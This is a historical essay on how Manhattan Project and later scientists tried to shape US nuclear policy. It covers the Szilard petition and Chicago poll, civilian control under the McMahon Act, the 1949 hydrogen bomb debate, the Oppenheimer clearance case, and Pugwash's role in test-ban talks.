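Kutchesfahani (2020) suggests in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* that the bombings might not have happened if the Truman administration had followed the Franck Report's advice. That is true almost by definition if the advice was to avoid a surprise attack. It is harder to say whether the war would then have ended as soon.

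Yoshida and von Hippel consider two demonstrations that the panel could have discussed. One was a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres across, wide enough to spare the land on either side. But the light would have peaked after about 1.5 seconds and faded to a tenth of its peak brightness within eight. Few officials would have been looking, and there would have been no damage to inspect the next morning. The other was an explosion over forested mountains within 50 kilometres of the capital. Tokyo would have seen the flash, and investigators could have visited a burnt and flattened area 3 kilometres wide. Yoshida and von Hippel think this second demonstration might possibly have impressed Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of two distant cities did.

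The Japanese response to Hiroshima gives some reason to doubt that a demonstration would have persuaded the country's leaders. The army's own investigators reported the damage accurately, but military leaders played it down and reportedly told the cabinet that the explosion could have been a conventional bomb. They could probably have explained away a demonstration that burnt a forest too. But Hiroshima is about 700 kilometres from Tokyo, and ministers might have found it harder to dismiss an explosion they had seen themselves.

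Historians also disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender. Yoshida and von Hippel follow Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, who gives more weight to the Soviet attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria two days after Hiroshima. Gar Alperovitz argues that American officials knew a Soviet declaration of war and a promise about the emperor would have been enough. Herbert Bix thinks Japan's leaders would probably not have surrendered even if Truman had made that promise, and Richard Frank stresses that the Japanese army's terms would have been unacceptable to any Allied government. If Hasegawa is right, a demonstration alone would probably have failed, but bombing cities was also less necessary than Stimson believed.

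A demonstration could have served the purpose Franck's group had in mind without ending the war. Its success would have depended on Stalin, and Yoshida and von Hippel also doubt that it would have succeeded in this way. They add that the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have created a stronger taboo against nuclear weapons than a harmless explosion would have.

### The two versions of the petition

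After the report failed, Szilard turned to a petition addressed to Truman. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) told colleagues that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He had little hope that it would influence events, but he thought scientists should put their opposition on record. He reminded them that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, though Germans who protested had risked their lives and liberty, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

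The first version, Szilard (1945), *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, is dated 3 July. It called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned. It asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Chicago laboratory signed it, but others objected to the wording, and Szilard rewrote it to win wider support.

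The final version, in Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*, is dated 17 July, the day after the first atomic test in New Mexico. Szilard removed the passages on ruthlessness and the comparison with German bombing. He added a warning that American cities would be in constant danger of sudden destruction if rival powers gained uncontrolled possession of atomic bombs, which brought the petition closer to the Franck Report. He also made the request conditional, asking Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved.

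Neither version of the Szilard petition asked for a demonstration. Scientists at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, signed a separate text asking the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction.

On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms at Potsdam, and Japan did not accept them. An official could have argued that this met the petition's first condition before Hiroshima. Szilard might have replied that the terms were not detailed enough, since they gave no guarantee about the emperor, and that they did not mention the atomic bomb. The petition had no part in the terms, which officials were already drafting in June, before Szilard wrote the petition's first version.

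Accounts of the petition give different numbers of signatures, mostly because they count different sites and versions, and otherwise because of the condition of the archive file. Gene Dannen's alphabetical list of Chicago signers, compiled from the National Archives copy, has 70 names, including Szilard's. The Atomic Archive's copy of Szilard's text gives 68, as does a copy that the government returned to him in 1957, while Compton remembered Szilard telling him 67. Gest, a biologist who had signed at Oak Ridge, went through the archive file decades later and found a bundle of loose typed sheets, some with a few signatures and others with none. He counted 67 names on the Chicago petition of 17 July, at least 67 on the Oak Ridge text, and 18 on another version dated 13 July, about 152 in all.

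Many more people might have signed the petition if they had been able to read it. Eugene Wigner, Szilard's ally in 1939, took it to Oak Ridge, where it spread quickly until the military stopped it, arguing that it was a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller decided not to circulate it. He later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it and that he was ashamed of agreeing. But Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who found evidence that Teller had shared Oppenheimer's view all along.

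### The Chicago poll

While the petition was circulating, Compton asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists. Farrington Daniels, the chemist who organised it, reported the result to him in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945). Daniels gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups. About two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled took part, each putting the number of one option in an envelope. Daniels dated the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday, so either the day or the date is wrong.

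| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most effective militarily in forcing a prompt surrender at the lowest cost to US forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Hold an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
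| Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People on both sides could claim a majority. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who managed the project's sites under Groves, added the first two rows and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News and World Report* later added the second and third rows and found that 72% wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before the bomb was used in combat.

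The poll result is hard to interpret because voters may have understood "a military demonstration in Japan" differently. Some may have imagined an attack on an isolated naval base, and others an explosion over open country. An official could even have described the destruction of Hiroshima as one, since the United States gave Japan three days before it bombed Nagasaki. However, only 15% chose the option closest to the government's plan, which was to use the bomb for the greatest military effect with no demonstration first. This is good evidence that most of the Chicago scientists who voted wanted something else. Few of them opposed all military use, as only 13% chose either of the two options that ruled it out.

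### How the petition ended up in a file

Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House, but his colleagues pressed him to use official channels. He reluctantly gave it to Compton on 19 July, when Truman was already at Potsdam. One copy was in a sealed envelope, with a request that only the person authorised to open the president's mail should open it.

Compton passed the papers to Nichols, who sent them to Groves on 25 July, the day the army issued the order to use the bomb. In his covering letter, Nichols recommended forwarding the papers to Truman "with the proper comments". He hoped this would encourage scientists with political ideas to keep to proper channels. He also told Groves that the papers and the poll, taken together, generally supported the existing plan.

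Groves kept the papers for another week. They reached Stimson's office on 1 August, and Harrison put them in a secret file. Several accounts explain this by saying that Stimson and Truman were both still in Europe. Truman was, but Gest, who gives the same explanation at one point, also writes that Stimson had returned on 30 July. If so, his staff could have shown him the petition five days before the attack.

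In a memorandum of May 1946, Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, recorded the reasons for filing the Szilard petition. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the use of the bomb and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel. He therefore saw "no useful purpose" in sending the petition on, particularly while the president was abroad. Arneson wrote this ten months later, when the government had an interest in showing that it had treated the scientists fairly, but his reasons fit the dates. The arrangement was weak because the panel had rejected the view that most of the signers held, yet Arneson treated its existence as proof that officials had heard them.

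Szilard later wrote a short story that joked about his having agreed to send the petition through Groves. In it, the Soviet Union tries him as a war criminal for his part in the bomb. When he offers the petition as his defence, the prosecutor replies that he should have known better than to send it that way.

### Groves's search for evidence

Groves distrusted Szilard and had kept him under surveillance. On 4 July, the day Szilard sent out his covering letter, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, who had once employed Szilard at Oxford. He asked what Cherwell and Szilard had discussed when they met in Washington in May 1943. Groves wrote that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation in the maintenance of security", and that he himself was collecting all the facts to avoid any unjustified action. Dannen, who published the letters in *Groves Seeks Evidence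 against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, explains that Groves asked because he could have accused Szilard of violating the Espionage Act if Szilard had told Cherwell anything secret.

Cherwell's reply of 12 July did not help Groves. Cherwell recalled that Szilard had mainly worried about how to prevent an arms race. When Cherwell had asked him a technical question, Szilard had refused to answer because he now worked for the American government. Cherwell described Szilard's security as "good to the point of brusqueness".

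The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History places this inquiry after the bombings, but the dates on the letters show that Groves began it while Szilard was still collecting signatures. There is no sign that the inquiry slowed the petition, but it does show that Groves, through whom the petition had to pass, regarded Szilard as a suspect.

The other signers had less protection than Szilard, who was well known. Dannen found two later lists in the same archive file that sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many had left the project. He concludes that officials used the lists to punish signers, which is plausible, but the lists alone do not prove it. Few signers worked on weapons after the war. Some could not get security clearance, and others did not want such work.

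### Lateness, secrecy, gatekeepers and the request itself

The simplest explanation is that both warnings came too late. Military planners had been choosing targets since late April, and the Interim Committee made its recommendation before Franck's group had finished writing. The United States had promised to obtain Britain's consent, and the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that Britain gave it on 4 July. By the time the petition reached Washington, the attack was only days away.

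But officials could still change the plan during those weeks. At Potsdam in late July, Truman agreed at Stimson's urging to remove Kyoto, Japan's old capital, from the list of targets. On 21 June, the committee also reconsidered the use of the bomb, and it had the panel's answer to the Franck Report when it did so. The report and the petition were much less likely to succeed because they came late, especially the petition, but their timing does not explain why the committee rejected the report.

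Secrecy prevented the scientists from appealing to anyone outside the project. Franck's group thought Americans might oppose using the bomb if they understood its effects, but could not test this without breaking the law. Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". Secrecy also kept the petition from most of the project's staff, many of whom did not know they were working on a bomb.

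After the war, the army used secrecy to hide that there had been a disagreement. When Szilard tried to publish the petition, an officer told him that Groves wanted it kept secret, probably because readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government did not release the petition until 1958. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that censors cut several purely political passages from the report before its publication in 1946. One deleted sentence expressed the fear that other nations would come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein was not quite certain of the word "nascent".

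Secret warnings can succeed, as the Frisch-Peierls memorandum did in Britain in 1940. But in 1945, secrecy left the scientists dependent on a few people who could pass a warning on or stop it.

The officials between Szilard and Truman are the best explanation for why the petition never reached him. Byrnes had already refused to pass on Szilard's memorandum, Groves delayed the petition, and Stimson's staff filed it. It is less clear whether Truman ever heard the case for a demonstration. The museum's *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?* states that nobody told him about the option. Clark Clifford, who later worked for Truman, recalled him saying that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. This recollection is weak evidence, because Clifford published it in 1991, long after Truman's death, and Truman had reason to claim that he had considered every option.

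The Franck Report got further than the petition. The panel discussed the idea of a demonstration, the committee accepted the panel's conclusion, and on 26 June Harrison summarised the report's main arguments for Stimson. Stimson may never have read the full text, but he had the substance of it almost six weeks before Hiroshima. Bard was a senior official and a member of the committee, so he did not need anyone to pass on his views. He asked only for a few days' warning before the bomb was used, and he failed too. The petition would probably have met the same response even if Groves had sent it on promptly.

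The remaining explanation is what the scientists asked for. Officials wanted Japan to surrender quickly, and they judged each proposal by whether it would help. In his 1947 article *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson wrote that he had wanted to give Japan's leaders "a tremendous shock". He was defending himself against critics, and Gest reports that Conant and McGeorge Bundy wrote much of the article. But the aim of producing the greatest psychological effect already appears in the committee's notes from May 1945, so he did not invent this reason afterwards. A demonstration or a warning would have reduced the shock, and waiting for an international agreement would have delayed the bomb's use while the war continued. Removing Kyoto from the target list did almost nothing to weaken the shock, because the air force could bomb another city.

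The report also conflicted with what some officials hoped to gain from the Soviet Union. Franck's group wanted to win Stalin's trust before an arms race began, but in May Stimson was calling the bomb a "master card" in American diplomacy. On 6 June he and Truman agreed that any nuclear partnership would require Soviet concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. Burr cites Sherwin's observation that the scientists and the administration both expected an atomic attack to shock the Russians, which the scientists considered a reason not to carry one out.

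Historians still dispute how much this diplomatic motive mattered. Alperovitz gives it great weight, while Barton Bernstein argues that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb once it was ready. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, Alex Wellerstein goes further in his 2025 book *The Most Awful Responsibility* and argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb. If Bernstein or Wellerstein is right, the petition's signers were asking Truman to stop something already under way, which is harder than influencing a decision he had yet to make.

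The petition therefore failed mainly because it came late and gatekeepers stopped it, while conflict with the goal of ending the war better explains why officials rejected the Franck Report and Bard's memorandum. Szilard had helped write both Chicago warnings, but neither the Franck Report's argument, which was mainly about national security, nor the petition's, which was mainly about morality, changed the plan. He was asking officials to give up an advantage in the middle of a war in return for an agreement with the Soviet Union that might never come.

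## Why did atomic scientists win civilian control in 1946 but lose on the hydrogen bomb in 1950?

After Hiroshima, the Manhattan Project's scientists could argue about atomic energy in public. Many went to Washington to oppose military control of it, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, who included some of the most eminent physicists in the country, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them in January 1950.

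### The campaign against the May–Johnson bill

In October 1945, Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, the administration's plan for running the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories in peacetime. The bill proposed a part-time commission on which serving military officers could sit. The army helped draft it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge thought the bill would keep their research under the army. They had tolerated army control during the war but now wanted to exchange results freely again. They particularly disliked the penalties for breaking security rules, which included ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The government history *The Manhattan Project* records that their senior colleagues Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer considered the bill acceptable.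 All three had sat on the Scientific Panel that rejected the demonstration proposed in the Franck Report.

The opponents formed local groups, including the Atomic Scientists of Chicago and the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes these groups as parts of one movement. In November 1945 they set up the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists, with a small Washington office and one secretary. They testified, wrote to members of Congress and talked to reporters. TIME's *The Atomic Age* (1945) reported that some spoke of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. It also reported that the House Military Affairs Committee was flooded with scientists' protests and was starting to overhaul the bill.

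The scientists also found allies with far more members than they had. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Congress of Industrial Organizations (a federation of trade unions), the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Farm Bureau. These organisations had voters all over the country, while a few thousand scientists could not threaten many politicians at the polls.

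Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, used a procedural move to hold up the May–Johnson bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support for it. On 20 December, Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a substitute bill.

### What the McMahon Act changed

McMahon's bill put a commission of full-time civilians in charge of atomic energy and gave it custody of the bombs. General Groves opposed it. He wanted a larger role for the military and tighter security. He also wanted part-time commissioners, because he thought more eminent people would accept part-time posts. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a conference committee then removed most of the substantive amendments, and Truman signed the Act.

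The scientists did not get everything they wanted. Vandenberg's amendment created a Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed forces could advise the commission and follow its work. Congress also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to supervise the programme. The scientists' defeat on secrecy was worse. After news broke in February 1946 that Soviet agents had obtained atomic information in Canada, legislators became less willing to relax security. The final Act allowed the death penalty for passing on secrets with intent to injure the United States. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied Congress, told The Harvard Crimson (*Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*) that the result was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been."

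The scientists deserve only part of the credit for the idea of civilian control. The Department of Energy's *Postscript* notes that when the war ended, policymakers already expected a largely civilian commission to take over the project. The May–Johnson bill also provided for civilian commissioners. Without the scientists' campaign, Congress would probably still have created a commission, but one with military officers on it and less authority over the weapons. The scientists made a difference mainly by delaying a bill that the administration backed, which gave McMahon time to offer a different one.

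International control, which the Franck Report had called for, was harder to achieve. In March 1946 a board chaired by David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading physicist, proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, presented this as a starting point for discussion. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to take the plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. The Department of Energy attributes the collapse of the talks to conflicts over national security and sovereignty. Insiders had written much of the American proposal, but it also needed Stalin's agreement,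 which they could not win by campaigning in Washington.

### The push for the "Super"

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the Super, gets much of its energy from joining light ones. This takes a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees, so the designers planned to set off the reaction with an atomic bomb. The main fuel, a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, was cheap, and adding more of it would make a bigger explosion, with no obvious upper limit.

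Physicists had studied the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", since 1942 but did little work on it after the war. In September 1949, radioactive debris over the Pacific showed that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The test was a focusing event, though many scientists had predicted a Soviet bomb by about that time. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five Atomic Energy commissioners, sent his colleagues a memorandum urging them to commit as much talent and money to the Super as the first atomic bomb had required, if necessary. He also got the memorandum to McMahon, now chairman of the Joint Committee, and to Truman through the National Security Council.

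*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces how a few scientists built support for the Super that month. Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez told McMahon over lunch on 10 October that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. A week later, McMahon gave the commission much the same warning. Edward Teller, who had worked on the Super since the war, wrote to colleagues at Los Alamos that the American position would be "hopeless" if the Russians demonstrated one first. These scientists were also warning the government about a danger, and they had no better information about the Soviet programme than their opponents had.

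### What the General Advisory Committee recommended

The commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin a crash programme, an all-out, high-priority effort. The McMahon Act had created this committee of nine, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

All eight opposed a crash programme. The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) also recommended more work on battlefield atomic bombs and studies of how to expand production, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. But they saw no way to find out whether a design worked without building and testing it, and they expected the weapon to devastate hundreds of square miles. They concluded that its use would go much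 further than the atomic bomb towards "exterminating civilian populations."

The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the hydrogen bomb, which they feared might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from starting its own, and that the United States could retaliate effectively with its atomic bombs if the Soviet Union ever used a hydrogen bomb. They also thought that the country could set an example of limits on war by refusing to build it.

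Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more cautious. They wanted Truman to declare it wrong to start such a programme and to invite other countries to pledge not to build the weapon either. They argued that the pledge would not need inspectors, because nobody could perfect the weapon without a test, and the United States could probably detect a test from a distance. They left open what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused.

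In December Lee DuBridge, a member of the majority and president of Caltech, estimated the military value of the Super. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy destroys 100 times the area. No realistic target was that large, and DuBridge thought that about thirty atomic bombs could usually do the same job. Each Super would use as much fissile material as four atomic bombs, and making its tritium, a form of hydrogen, would take up reactor time that could produce material for four more. DuBridge therefore counted each Super as displacing eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he still found the Super two to three times cheaper than atomic bombs for each square mile destroyed. He considered that a small advantage, but he was conceding more than the October report, which had called it uncertain whether the Super would be cheaper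 at all.

McMahon used similar arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. He told Truman that 143 atomic bombs could destroy the same 1,000 square miles as one Super, and asked why using one bomb was less moral. The committee could partly answer him, because the smaller bombs could also be used on smaller targets, while the Super was useful mainly against cities. But its members had accepted a growing stock of atomic bombs, and their case for retaliation depended on a willingness to use them.

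The committee's record weakened its case too. It had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 but did not explain why it now wanted none. On 21 October, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon." Nine days later he signed the majority's statement. He later said Conant had persuaded him, partly by predicting that churches and other groups would approve of a firm stand.

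### Secrecy and Truman's decision

Those groups never had the chance. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough about the Super for Truman to make a public statement. Instead, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the weapon publicly after a senator mentioned it on television and the *Washington Post* reported it on 18 November. The order did not cover outsiders. Harold Urey, a Chicago chemist who had opposed the May–Johnson bill, and Arthur Compton, who had run the wartime Chicago laboratory, both publicly supported the bomb in January.

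The advisers' views did reach Truman. On 9 November, the Atomic Energy Commission sent him *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), which enclosed the committee's report. Lilienthal, now the commission's chairman, and two colleagues recommended against developing the weapon at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, then develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Their position was close to Fermi and Rabi's, although Strauss and Dean wanted enforceable controls and secret talks, but nobody built a coalition around approaching Moscow before developing the bomb.

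Supporters of the Super kept working after the committee's members had gone home, which Rabi later regretted. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds. He also quoted the Scientific Panel's June 1945 recommendation that the government study thermonuclear reactions, and pointed out that some of the panel's members now sat on the advisory committee. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not. In January 1950 they also answered the committee's moral objections, and Truman said their paper made a lot of sense.

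Truman had asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him on the hydrogen bomb. Johnson favoured it and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson's view mattered most. Acheson had worked with Oppenheimer on international control and met him privately to hear the case against the bomb. Gordon Arneson, who in 1946 had recorded why officials filed away the Szilard petition, remembered Acheson asking afterwards how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

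On 31 January 1950, all three men recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, Lilienthal reluctantly. Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. He had been leaning that way for weeks, and Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable by then.

Conant, Oppenheimer and others blamed secrecy for their defeat, but a Gallup poll taken around the time of the announcement only partly supports them. It found 73% in favour of building the bomb and 18% against, which suggests that an open debate would not have won a majority for renouncing it. But about half of those polled wanted the government to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before deciding, so public pressure might have helped Fermi and Rabi more than it helped Conant.

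The United States tested its first thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952, using a design that physicists had not thought of in 1949. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a 1975 Scientific American article, the weapons physicist Herbert York judged the committee's advice "basically correct". The committee's forecast of Soviet progress was less accurate. The majority had thought it by no means certain that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within a decade, but the Soviets tested a true hydrogen bomb in 1955.

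### The case against Oppenheimer

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which Strauss now chaired, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges covered his past ties to Communists and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board under Gordon Gray held hearings in April and May 1954. It found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. TIME's *The Atom* quoted the board's concern that he "may have departed his role as scientific adviser" by using his influence in matters beyond technical judgement.

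The commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June. The majority based the decision on defects in Oppenheimer's character and on his associations (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). Its most serious example was a story he had invented for an army intelligence officer in 1943 about a Soviet attempt to obtain information. The majority wrote that neither the commission nor the Gray Board had attached importance to his views in the 1949 debate.

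The Gray Board criticised Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb after Truman approved it. The Atomic Energy Commission's majority also cited his testimony about the General Advisory Committee's 1949 meeting as evidence of dishonesty. Oppenheimer had testified that the committee was "surprisingly unanimous" and that he had not known Seaborg's view, but Seaborg had written to him before the meeting that he could not conclude the country should not build the weapon. In *Dissenting Opinion of Henry De Wolf Smyth* (1954), Smyth replied that Oppenheimer had little to gain by hiding a letter that he then left in the files he handed over. Smyth, who had voted with Lilienthal in 1949, called the hydrogen bomb charges the most important and found no evidence for them.

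Smyth thought the lie of 1943 inexcusable, but responsible officials had known about it for years and had kept Oppenheimer as an adviser, so old facts alone do not explain why he lost his clearance in 1954. His advice on the hydrogen bomb had since made him powerful opponents, and it probably helped turn a known problem into a reason for removing him. An editorial in *Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics (AIP), warned that scientists might now give governments advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid."

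Oppenheimer never regained his clearance and died in 1967. In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the commission had used an unfair process that violated its own rules.

### Did official rank help?

The committee's members got a hearing because of their rank. Their report went to Truman within ten days, whereas Szilard's 1945 petition never reached him. Acheson, the most influential of the president's three advisers on the question, listened to Oppenheimer in person. The committee did much better than most insiders at reaching the decision-maker and prompting discussion, but it did not change the decision.

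The advisers' official rank also made it harder for them to recruit allies. Truman's order silenced them just as the argument became public, while the scientists of 1945 had been free to work with unions and women's clubs. Nor did the advisers have the highest standing on a military question. Truman could set their judgement against that of the Joint Chiefs, and Lawrence and Teller gave him scientific support for doing so. Senior physicists' backing had not been decisive in 1945 either, when the May–Johnson bill failed even though they had accepted it.

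In 1946 the junior scientists asked Congress to change who ran a programme that would continue to make bombs, whereas in 1949 the advisers asked a president to forgo a weapon weeks after the Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly. The different outcomes therefore do not show that junior scientists with public allies are simply more persuasive. McMahon and Urey both sided with the scientists' movement against the May–Johnson bill, and both later supported the hydrogen bomb. For both men, the Soviet test and the nature of the request seem to have mattered more than who was asking. McMahon knew what the advisory committee had written and called it "suicidal", so a better channel for the advice would not have won him over.

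## How much did the Pugwash conferences change arms control treaties?

The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 could advise only the American government, not the Soviet one. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought American, Soviet and other scientists together in private, so that each could take ideas back to their own government. Supporters credit the conferences with contributing to the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The evidence of their influence is stronger for the 1972 treaty, but still incomplete.

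### From a manifesto to private meetings

On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London. It had eleven signatories, nine of them Nobel laureates, including Albert Einstein, who signed shortly before he died. The manifesto warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race and asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully. This was too general for an official to act on, but the manifesto also called on scientists to "assemble in conference", which led to the Pugwash conferences.

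Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how the first meeting was organised by Russell and a few physicists, including Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for the meeting and lent his house in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Afterwards a five-member Continuing Committee took charge. It included Rotblat, the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report.

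The committee decided whom to invite. Scientists came as individuals, in Rotblat's words "representing nobody but ourselves", and were not to repeat outside the room who had said what. A conference usually lasted three to five days, and participants argued about one another's papers, which they had read beforehand. Small rooms were set aside for private talks, and there were picnics, concerts and walks, where people could speak more freely. The organisers published a general statement at the end, but mainly hoped that participants would pass ideas quietly to political contacts at home.

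At first the Western organisers had few contacts in government. Rotblat and Rabinowitch were outsiders in London and Washington, where officials suspected the conferences of serving Moscow. The Soviet members of the committee belonged to their country's scientific and political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. Western governments became more interested after the Moscow conference of 1960. People close to power began to attend, among them Henry Kissinger, Solly Zuckerman from Britain, and Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser.

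### Why the organisers broke with their first sponsor

The organisers justified the conferences by arguing that scientists shared a common language and could put national loyalties aside in discussion. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths. They think the leaders knew the claims were mostly untrue but found them useful, because the claims gave scientists a reason to come and governments a reason to take the conferences seriously. In practice, delegates often argued along national lines.

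Eaton had a different idea of what the conferences were for. He had already held meetings of educators and diplomats at Pugwash, and he thought writers and scholars could do as much as scientists to prevent a war. He also attacked American foreign policy in public, and in a 1958 television interview he compared the FBI to the Gestapo. Conservative commentators used his remarks against the scientists he funded. The committee wanted scientists to discuss narrower technical questions without publicity, so it stopped taking his money. Its official history later described him as little more than a generous host.

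This protected the scientists' claim to be neutral experts, but it was expensive. The American group estimated that it needed $50,000 in 1963 but managed on about half of that in most years, according to a summary by the funder Open Philanthropy.

### The dispute over underground tests

A ban on nuclear tests needs a way to detect violations. Explosions in the air spread radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but an underground explosion may leave only seismic waves, which can look like those of an earthquake. Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958 to work out what instruments could detect. According to a CIA article on the meeting, they agreed that, with enough stations, they could identify at least 90% of disturbances the size of a five-kiloton explosion and locate them to within about five miles. One-kiloton explosions were harder to identify.

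The United States wanted to settle the doubtful cases by sending inspectors to the site, but Soviet leaders suspected that the inspectors would be spies. According to Physics Today, when experts met again in 1959, they interpreted the same seismic data along national lines, with the Americans stressing the limits of any monitoring system. American opponents of a ban also argued that the Soviet Union could make an explosion look 300 times weaker by setting it off in a huge, deep cavern. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) call this claim an exaggeration in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*.

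Pugwash held two conferences in England in 1962. In *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962), the physicist Freeman Dyson, who attended, describes the August meeting in Cambridge as small and informal and the September one in London, which had 175 delegates, as very different. In London, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed a compromise that became known as the "black box". Each country would accept unmanned seismic stations in its earthquake zones, with the recording equipment sealed so that the host could not tamper with it. Foreigners would need to visit only the stations, not every place where the ground had shaken.

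The Soviet government took up the idea before the end of the year. Hansard (1962) records that on 19 December a member of the British Parliament asked about a Soviet proposal to place three black boxes on Soviet territory. A minister replied that Britain was still trying to find out what the Soviets had in mind. He thought unmanned stations could help to detect and identify some events, but not all, so some inspections would still be necessary. The US government similarly regarded the boxes as a supplement to inspections and ordinary detection systems, according to a March 1963 newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists.

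The two sides were then close to agreeing on the number of inspections. In January 1963 the Soviet Union accepted three a year, as it had between 1959 and 1961. The United States lowered its demand from ten or twelve to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, and the talks stalled there.

That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Because it still allowed underground tests, it required neither inspectors nor black boxes. The black box is the clearest case of an idea moving from a Pugwash meeting into a government's negotiating position. It may have encouraged both sides to keep talking the previous winter, but it did not lead to the ban on all tests that its inventors wanted.

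### Fallout and the Cuban crisis

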